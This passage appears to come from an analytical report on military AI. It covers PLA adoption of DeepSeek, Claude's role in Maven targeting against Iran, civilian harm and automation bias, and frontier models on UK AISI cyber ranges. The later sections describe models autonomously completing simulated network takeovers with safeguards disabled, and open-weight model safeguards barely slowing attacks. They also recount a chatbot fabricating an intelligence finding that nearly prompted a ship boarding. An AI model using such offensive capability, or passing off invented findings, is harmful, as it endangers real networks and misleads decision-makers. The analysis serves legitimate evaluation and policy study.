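- On 10 July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment for practising on computer systems. The model had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

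These notices could mean that the PLA's use of AI is moving from office work towards command and cyber operations, but three notices selected by congressional investigators can't establish a trend. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. After issuing a notice, a unit still has to choose a supplier, install the equipment and train people. The committees' chairmen, Republicans who want to reduce American dependence on Chinese models, have a reason to stress the military connection. But China presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases out of public notices, so the PLA may be further ahead than the notices suggest.

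There is some evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek in less sensitive areas. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found that the model has become part of the PLA's modernisation of military healthcare, according to The Cipher Brief. As with GenAI.mil, most known uses are far from combat.

Chinese military researchers also use American models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and found that researchers linked to the PLA often used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs (*Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, NDTV). Researchers in Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run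 entirely inside military networks.

The unit published this in 2025, although OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 in 2022, so it was either working with an old model or slow to publish. The example shows that distillation can reduce the adoption delay as well as the model lag, because armed forces can run a small model locally instead of sending secrets to a supplier.

### What civil-military fusion makes easier

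Civil-military fusion is the Chinese government's policy of having companies, universities and the armed forces share technology. The Cipher Brief overstates the difference this makes when it argues that China could put its tech sector to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States "has to pass a bill first". The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on a presidential directive, and Chinese units still have to publish notices and buy servers.

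The policy does make it easier for the PLA to work with companies and universities. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It would be much harder for a Chinese company to refuse the PLA, or for its employees to protest. Civilian universities can do research for military units, and officers can talk to developers early on. The House committees reported that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

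Open weights may help the PLA even more than the policy does. A military unit can install a DeepSeek model on an isolated network without asking the company, so a notice that names DeepSeek isn't evidence that the company is working with the PLA. The unit can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, which makes testing easier. American law prohibits the Pentagon from using DeepSeek, and most of the best American models are closed, so American forces depend more on their suppliers' cooperation.

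### What may hold the PLA back

Steckler could interview American officials and draw on his own service, while foreign researchers rarely get comparable access to the PLA. Explanations of what slows the PLA's adoption of new models therefore sound plausible but are more speculative.

Data is probably one of the main obstacles. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and has few recent records of how its plans and equipment perform in combat. Hegseth's strategy describes two decades of American operational data as an advantage that no other military can replicate. The advantage is smaller in practice. An Army project manager said in 2024 that the service's data was "all over the place" and unlabelled, and a naval technology officer said that the navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. Much of the American data also comes from wars against insurgents,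 which would be of little use in training a model for a naval war with China. The PLA can produce some data through exercises, though an exercise usually reflects what its planners expect an enemy to do.

Secrecy makes the data problem worse. A unit that can't send classified material to an outside model has to run one on its own computers, which limits the size of the model and requires skilled staff in many places. The American forces have the same problem, but they can pay several suppliers to install large models on classified networks.

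The PLA's centralised command could help or hinder its use of AI. Its commanders share authority with political officers, and the Communist Party closely controls both. A central headquarters can order every unit to install the same system. But units adapt new technology by experimenting and reporting what went wrong, and junior officers may be reluctant to do either if superiors punish failure. A recommendation that arrives in seconds is also of little use to an officer who has to wait an hour for permission to act on it. The PLA may therefore benefit more from AI in its senior headquarters, where a few commanders have to absorb a great deal of information, than in its front-line units.

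Soldiers' trust in an AI system depends partly on combat experience, because they learn when to rely on it by watching it succeed and fail. An army at peace has fewer chances to do so. China is reportedly training soldiers to fight enemy AI by corrupting its data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. Officers who practise this will know how easily such systems can fail, which may make them more cautious about their own. Combat experience doesn't guarantee a willingness to change, however. The American Army had two decades of it and still treated drones as support for its helicopters.

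### Working out the head start

The head start is L + B − A, where L is the model lag, B is the follower's adoption delay, and A is the leader's adoption delay. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for the United States or China.

Suppose the model lag is four months, the leader's armed force needs 24 months to adopt the model, and the follower's needs 18. The leader's head start is 4 + 18 − 24 = −2 months, so the follower fields its model two months before the leader.

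If the leader needs only one month and the follower needs 12, the leader is ready in month 1 and the follower in month 16. The head start is 4 + 12 − 1 = 15 months, although the leader's companies are no further ahead than before.

The Cipher Brief calls the American lead in models "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The first example supports this, but the second shows that a short lead adds to the advantage of a force that adopts quickly.

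Both examples could also describe the same armed force. It might offer a new chatbot to office staff within a month but need two years to connect the same model to a targeting system. Its rival could therefore be behind in one use and ahead in another, so a single adoption delay for all of the Pentagon or all of the PLA would be misleading.

The formula also assumes that an army adopts a model only once. If companies release a better one every few months, a force that needs 24 months to adopt a model will receive one that is long out of date. A force that can replace models easily has an advantage that lasts beyond any single release. This is the best argument for Hegseth's 30-day rule, because much of the work of connecting a model to data and networks carries over to the next version.

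### When speed backfires

The case for speed is strongest where failure does little harm. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve unmanned systems. It has since cut that to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". Slow testing has drawbacks too. The US Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew about a year after the 2012 contract but did not get clearance for operations until 2019, and the navy decided to retire it in 2024. An American success was the LUCAS attack drone, which a small company copied from Iran's Shahed. It was flying in combat less than a year after the contract.

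Other systems have failed after being rushed into service. Limited initial testing left Replicator's main drone unprepared for the electronic jamming in Ukraine. In Vietnam, the American military hurriedly introduced the M-16 rifle, leaving marines with a weapon that was prone to fail. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the 30-day rule could defeat its own purpose with AI, because operators will learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and will work around it. They also warn that people can defer too readily to a model that gives confident recommendations, complete with coordinates.

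The head-start formula can take this into account. If a force fields a model after a months, and there is a probability p that it fails badly enough for the force to withdraw it, which costs another R months of repairs and rebuilding trust, the average adoption delay is:

A = a + p × R

Suppose that withdrawing a failed model delays a force by 18 months. A force that fields the model after one month runs a 40 percent risk of failure, and three more months of testing would cut this to 5 percent. Without the extra testing, the average delay is 1 + 0.4 × 18 = 8.2 months. With it, the average is 4 + 0.05 × 18 = 4.9 months, so the force that tests longer has a reliable system sooner, on average. In general, extra testing saves time if it takes fewer months than the reduction in the risk of failure (p) multiplied by the delay from a withdrawal (R).

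The result is different for office software, because staff can go back to the old model almost immediately. If a withdrawal adds a delay of only half a month, the hasty force is delayed by an average of 1.2 months and the careful one by about four. The Pentagon can therefore reasonably put new models on GenAI.mil within 30 days, provided it protects sensitive data and users check the results.

Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, describes how to move from easy uses of AI to harder ones. He recommends placing AI engineers in ordinary units to find tasks that are simple but mentally taxing. For example, four aircraft may have to keep at least two over something they are protecting while the others refuel. If the tanker moves unexpectedly, software can quickly work out when each pair has to leave, which a busy pilot would find difficult. But Sweeney would not try out a new fuel-planning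 tool on a flight across an ocean. The Pentagon has taken a step toward his recommendation with a GenAI.mil task force, which Collins says has already placed technical experts in operational units.

Armed forces can also lower R by keeping the old system running and practising the switch back to it. That makes fast adoption safer for planning, logistics and intelligence summaries, where someone can usually correct a mistake before it does serious harm. It helps much less with weapons, because withdrawing a faulty targeting model, even within an hour, doesn't undo the strikes it has already led to.

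## AI-supported targeting in the 2026 American campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the United States named its part of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. For 38 days, American staffs used Anthropic's Claude, a frontier model running inside the Maven Smart System, to help choose what to bomb.

Maven let a small staff handle far more targets than before. Its effect on the war is harder to establish, because American forces also had plenty of missiles and a list of targets chosen in advance, and Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences in 2025.

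### From sensor data to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017 and now covers several AI tools. Most staff use it through the Maven Smart System, a live map made by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, describes how a target passes through it:

1. The system collects drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
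2. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label and accepts or rejects it.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the target, using time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. A user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drones or satellites.

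In Iran the system also suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian site citing a Washington Post report.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff used to need eight or nine systems for this work and moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If he is right, much of the time saved came from putting the data in one place, which doesn't require a frontier model.

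Claude added the ability to work with text. An analyst can ask a language model questions in ordinary English, or have it summarise intelligence reports and draft courses of action. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. In a hypothetical case, a vision model might mark a truck outside the same warehouse on three nights. A language model could connect those sightings with an intercepted message about a missile unit and draft a proposal to strike the warehouse. It could also make a false connection and draft an equally well-written proposal.

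An anonymous official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats this claim without supporting measurements. The accounts of Claude's role in Iran also rely on unnamed people. OODA Loop cites three who spoke to The Washington Post, and Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* cites others who spoke to Bloomberg. The Pentagon had by then banned Claude because Anthropic wanted limits on its use, but the model was too central to Maven for the military to remove it at once.

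### Targets proposed, approved and struck

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Kane and Chaudhry give roughly the same number for the targets that Central Command generated and ranked with Claude. Targets generated and targets struck are different counts, which would match only if the military struck nearly everything the system proposed. Caine also mentioned hundreds of "preplanned targets", so the first day's total is weak evidence of how fast Maven could find new ones.

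The figure of 5,000 a day comes from Manson, who says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. American forces struck far fewer targets than the system could process. Stanley gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day, although Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) also calls them 13,000 airstrikes, and several strikes can hit one target.

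None of these figures shows how many proposals officers approved or how many they rejected. The rejection rate would be the most useful number because it would give some idea of whether human approval was a real check.

The comparison with Iraq is doubtful too. Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion, which implies somewhat under 500 targets a day in 2003. CSIS says the first day in Iran was a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. If American forces struck several hundred targets a day in 2003, the limit can't have been 100. CSIS may mean something narrower, such as targets that staff found and struck on the same day.

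In the 2003 Iraq war, aircraft had to support an invading army from the first days, whereas Epic Fury was an air and missile campaign. The Iraq war opened with a small attack aimed at Saddam Hussein, and the main bombing started the next day, so the comparison depends on which 24 hours are counted. A larger share of the bombs dropped in Iraq were unguided. One count may also treat an airfield as a single target while another lists each hangar. A fair comparison would use the same definition of a target and allow for the number of aircraft and missiles available.

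The evidence on staffing is better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 cell that handled urgent targets, which had the help of more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than wars, and the 20 don't include the engineers elsewhere who maintain the data feeds, but the difference is about a hundredfold, so there would still be a gap after quite large corrections.

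### How much of the effect was due to AI

About 57 hours into the war, Caine said that the strikes had established local air superiority. The opening attack had also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hvylya reports that one of The Washington Post's sources said Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations" and reduced Iran's ability to strike back. The source, who was familiar with the system, was giving an opinion and did not separate the software's effect from that of other American capabilities.

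The United States attacked with a large force. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* lists B-2 stealth bombers, Tomahawk cruise missiles, F-35 fighters and cheap LUCAS attack drones, with Israel striking at the same time. India TV (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 900 missiles in the first 12 hours. Maven could help choose targets for these missiles, but a force with a tenth as many missiles would have had little use for a list of 1,000 targets.

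*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites officials who counted more than 2,000 distinct targets in the first 96 hours of the campaign, or about 1,000 on the first day and an average of roughly 330 on each of the next three. The remaining 11,000 or so, spread over 34 days, average about 320 a day. If these totals count the same thing, the pace fell by two thirds after the first day and then stayed level. The targeting system can process 5,000 targets a day, so a shortage of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting probably limited the pace more than the system did.

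Staff used the system heavily. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified usage rose by 89 percent from one month to the next, while peak daily usage rose by 4,425 percent and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens. The much steeper rise in tokens suggests that the language tools went from occasional to routine use during the war, but it doesn't show whether their answers were good.

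### Civilian harm

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that an American investigation, then still under way, had found the United States responsible. The school adjoined a Revolutionary Guard base, and the cause was reportedly out-of-date intelligence (Breaking Defense).

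None of these accounts shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, and similar errors happened long before AI. Defence Secretary Hegseth had also said the war would have "no stupid rules of engagement", and looser rules can raise civilian deaths whatever software a headquarters uses. Still, if old data caused the error, moving faster from that data to a strike would have made it harder to catch.

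Earlier uses of Maven don't suggest that it makes strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the American military introduced Maven's software there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, so AI may not explain the increase.

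A 2019 case from Syria shows more directly what can go wrong. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software correctly detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, but the detection gave no information about who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters killed two farm labourers and blew off the right arm of a third man, Barakat. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

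### How long a reviewer has

Stanley's answer to the risk of error is a "human-machine team" in which software processes the data and people supply context and legal judgment. That depends on how much time people have. Assume that 50 reviewers are on duty at every hour of the day, a staffing figure invented for this example. Together they have 50 × 24 × 60 = 72,000 person-minutes a day:

- At 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 72 person-minutes.
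- At 5,000 targets a day, each gets about 14.

A reviewer with 72 minutes per target could look at recent images, find out what the neighbouring buildings are for, read the original reports and consult a lawyer, but one with 14 minutes would have to skip some of these checks. If two people have to review each target independently, each gets seven minutes. If one target in ten is near a school or hospital and takes an hour, about nine minutes remain for each of the others. Keeping the full 72 minutes at the higher rate would take 250 reviewers on duty at all times, which means 750 people working eight-hour shifts.

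The calculation should count every proposed target, because reviewers also have to examine the ones they reject. At the campaign's average of 342 targets a day, the same 50 reviewers would have three and a half hours per target if the military struck everything it considered. If they rejected four out of five proposals, they would have 42 minutes for each proposal.

Planners can review fixed targets months before a war, which removes much of the time pressure on the first day. But an early review can go out of date, and someone then has to find time to repeat it.

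### Automation bias and model errors

Even a reviewer with enough time may not check a target carefully, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. According to GZERO Media, Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

Experiments have found the same tendency in other settings. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. On the monitoring part of the task, people with the aid did worse than people without it, missing events that the computer failed to flag. They also followed the computer's wrong advice when it contradicted their training and other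 instruments that were always correct.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), using an identification task with a national-security setting. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This is worrying for a military that has recently given AI tools to more than a million people, many of whom presumably know a little about AI. But the participants were ordinary citizens, and trained targeters may behave differently.

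Over-trust does more harm the more often the model is wrong. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and invented answers about things that don't exist up to 94 percent of the time. HalluLens dates from April 2025, so it tested models that are now old. Its short factual questions also test recall from training, whereas a model in Maven works largely from documents and detections that the system supplies. HalluLens therefore doesn't measure the model's error rate in Maven, which could be far lower.

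Even a low error rate would matter at this scale. If 1 percent of 5,000 daily proposals were wrong, reviewers would have 50 bad targets to find each day. They would miss five if they caught 90 percent of them, and 25 if they caught half.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes the best-known AI error of the war, which did not involve a strike. It reports that the military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false claim that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

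Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered the mistake.

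The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first because a report in the official format, unlike a chatbot's answer, looks as if colleagues have already checked it. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and that one source knew of similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust these tools.

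Many outlets repeated the story, but all relied on CNN, which had four unnamed sources. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied it, telling The Daily Beast that it doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, so the episode is not evidence about Maven or Claude. The claim that it "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding with a protest instead of force.

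Four sources agree on the main events, so something of this kind still probably happened. Boarding a ship takes preparation, which gave officials a last chance to reread the report and catch the error. A missile strike might not have given them that chance.

### Good data, human judgment and tempo

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) gives a general reason to expect such failures. Commercial AI works well because companies have plenty of data, repeat the same tasks and operate under stable rules. But wars are rare, and the enemy hides, lies and changes its behaviour.

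Lindsay also argues that automation makes whatever it can't replace more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases demand for butter and jam. He and Avi Goldfarb applied this idea to war in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). When machines can make predictions easily, an armed force needs more good data and more people who can judge which predictions matter and what to do about them. Lindsay expects AI to work best in the more orderly parts of military work and to create a good deal of extra administration.

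The campaign against Iran fits Lindsay's argument better than the headlines suggest. American planners had prepared many targets in advance and soon controlled the air locally, so conditions were unusually orderly for a war. If the reports are right, bad data led to the strike on the school, and human judgment prevented the boarding of the ship. But Lindsay also joked that war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be", and that prediction looks less safe now that a targeting staff of 20 can do the work of 2,000.

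Commanders reply that acting quickly can overwhelm an opponent even if some decisions are wrong. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools let commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react", according to *Pentagon's AI hit 1,000 targets*. Caine said that the opening strikes were meant to "daze and confuse" Iran's forces. On this view, striking the wrong targets wastes munitions and may kill civilians, but a defender that has lost its headquarters and communications can't exploit the mistakes.

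The argument is strongest for targets that move. Suppose a country has 1,000 missile launchers, and a tenth of those still intact and in the open hide at the end of each day. An attacker that hits all of them on the first day destroys 1,000, while one that hits 100 a day destroys only about 710 before the rest have hidden.

Iran suffered heavy losses on the first day, including the death of its supreme leader, but the campaign still lasted more than five weeks. A stronger opponent could also degrade the targeting data by shooting down drones, jamming signals and setting out decoys. If four out of five targets on the list were decoys, only 1,000 of the 5,000 that a system proposed each day would be real, and the 50 reviewers would have 14 minutes to check each one.

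## Claude Mythos and cyber operations

A lead of a few months in AI may be worth more in cyber operations than in other kinds of warfare, because a model can break into computers without the aircraft and missiles that a better targeting model needs to be of much use. The best-known model of this kind is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. It came before Mythos 5, which the US government barred foreigners from using that June.

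### Why cyber units can adopt a model quickly

Cyber operations use software to attack software, so a military cyber unit can use a better model without buying new weapons or moving them to a theatre of war. Its staff already work at computers, and they find out quickly whether the model is any good because an attempt to enter a practice network usually succeeds or fails within days.

Short adoption delays make the model lag more important in the formula L + B − A. If each side takes one to two months to adopt a model, their delays differ by at most a month, so the model lag makes up nearly all of the leader's head start.

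Software flaws also lose their value to attackers over time. An attacker can exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, until the maker issues a fix and the victim installs it. If a military gets a flaw-finding model a year late, others may already have fixed many of the flaws the model finds.

Some of the delay in cyber operations remains even with a better model. To attack an air-defence network, for example, a force also needs access to it, knowledge of which computers matter, and permission from someone who has considered the side effects. A better model may help with the first two, but it doesn't make permission come faster.

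### What the British tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

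AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 37 percent of the time if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so the improvement was probably real.

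Anthropic did not stay ahead for long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and according to The Decoder, both companies' models averaged around 22 steps. The table adds results for later models and Chinese models, including Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI tested jointly.

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | None |
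| Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The simulation is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI has deliberately left a route through it. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks that it can already reach.

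A rough calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. An attacker who has a 30 percent chance of success on each attempt and can try ten times without consequences has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If defenders notice half of the failed attempts and shut the attacker out for good when they do, that chance falls to 46 percent.

### Later models against a better-protected network

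AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two had done so. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

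The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also lists caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error let the models start with more access than AISI intended. Zero Energy ran automated security software, but no people or AI systems were there to respond to the attack. Zero Energy was also small and had no cloud services, unlike the networks of most real organisations.

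An outside test suggests that models have improved more at breaking in than at staying hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on small individual tasks. The success rate rose from 94 to 100 percent for simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent for finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 percent for evasion. An intelligence service usually wants to remain in a network unnoticed, so the newer model may be less of an advance for espionage than the Zero Energy result suggests.

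OpenAI rates Astra's cyber abilities as "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can produce working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general instruction. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. Both judgements can be right if "hardened" and "fully hardened" mean different things. The "Critical" rating therefore doesn't show whether Astra could get into a well-run military network.

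### The National Security Agency's trials

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks. It also tests the security of American military systems. Nearly everything the public knows about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from anonymous sources.

On 19 April, twelve days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was already using it. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). If the sources were right, the NSA began using Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, and did so far sooner than the Pentagon's office staff, who waited six months for ChatGPT.

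The strongest claim about defence comes from one official, who told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems within hours. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that intelligence agencies were testing their own networks. The official did not say that the model had exploited the flaws that quickly, which would have been much harder.

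Reports of offensive use are vaguer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA and that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations. A person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The reporting doesn't establish that anyone had used the model in a live operation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

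In August The New York Times described the trials as experimental. As retold in Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, officials said the NSA was using Mythos to test American military networks and to search for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Officials were still trying to find out whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. So even if the NSA had Mythos within two weeks, it apparently did not know four months later how well the model worked against the most valuable targets.

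One recently departed senior official compared giving up Mythos entirely to "unilateral disarmament". NSA officials had argued that repairing military systems would be much harder without it. Officials who want to keep a tool have a reason to stress its value, but their argument for using it defensively is at least consistent with the British tests.

### Repairing one's own systems or entering a rival's

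An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software has to decide whether to tell the maker or keep it secret. If it tells the maker, the fix protects its own side, but also any rival who installs it. If it keeps the flaw secret, it can use it against a rival, but its own side's hospitals, ministries and ships remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. The choice is easier when only one side uses the software, because the agency can repair its own side's specialised systems without helping a rival, and can exploit a rival's without leaving its own side at risk.

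How much a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly they repair flaws. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that shares Mythos for defence, found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Suppose a country has 10,000 such flaws and repairs 10 percent of the remaining ones each month. It still has about 6,600 after four months and 4,800 after seven. If it repairs 40 percent each month, it has about 1,300 after four months and 280 after seven. In this example, a fast defender with a four-month lead is much safer than a slow one with a seven-month lead.

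An attacker can use a months-long lead in AI models to break into a rival's networks. The intruder may be able to stay after the rival repairs the original flaw, so an early break-in can remain valuable after the lead has gone. A secret collection of unused flaws is worth less over time, because the rival may find and repair them.

A state doesn't need the best model to attack. Chinese hackers got into American communications and infrastructure networks in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, told The New York Times that such threats existed before AI became a major concern, and that AI could greatly increase their speed and scale. An American lead in models would therefore not prevent Chinese attacks, though it could help the United States find weaknesses before China does.

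### When a rival gets a similar model

AISI estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks that each test one skill. The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

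Kimi K3 fits this estimate. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, one more than Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It also completed the whole attack once, three months after Mythos Preview's announcement. A follower can evidently succeed occasionally before it can succeed reliably, and occasional success may be enough for an attacker with many possible targets.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models complete 80 percent of the time, measured in human working time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a four-month lag means the leading model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)), and a seven-month lag means about 2.8 times. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the trend, and AISI warns that its lag estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

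Once a rival has a similar model, it can find and repair the flaws the leader was saving for an attack, and it can search the leader's own systems for unrepaired flaws. A leader that used its head start to prepare attacks and neglected repairs would then be in the worst position.

Open weights also enable attackers other than the main rival, including small states and criminals. The safeguards on the open-weight models that AISI tested hardly impeded its work. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

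AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities would appear between January and April 2027.

### Who benefits from early access

There are good reasons to think early access mainly helps defence. Developers can choose trustworthy users, and a fix to a common program protects everyone who installs it, including states that never had access to the model. In one small example, AISI reports that its staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of their research platform for faults, and found and fixed several real ones. Anthropic was extending access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

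But that leaves out most of the world's states. A fix also helps only those who install it, and it may harm those who don't, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Some old systems no longer receive fixes.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, repair or monitor them properly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. This is sound advice for a company with a forgotten server, but a hospital or power station may have no replacement for the system it would have to switch off. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, said many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. He also said the tests don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, but a poorly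 funded ministry is unlikely to have one.

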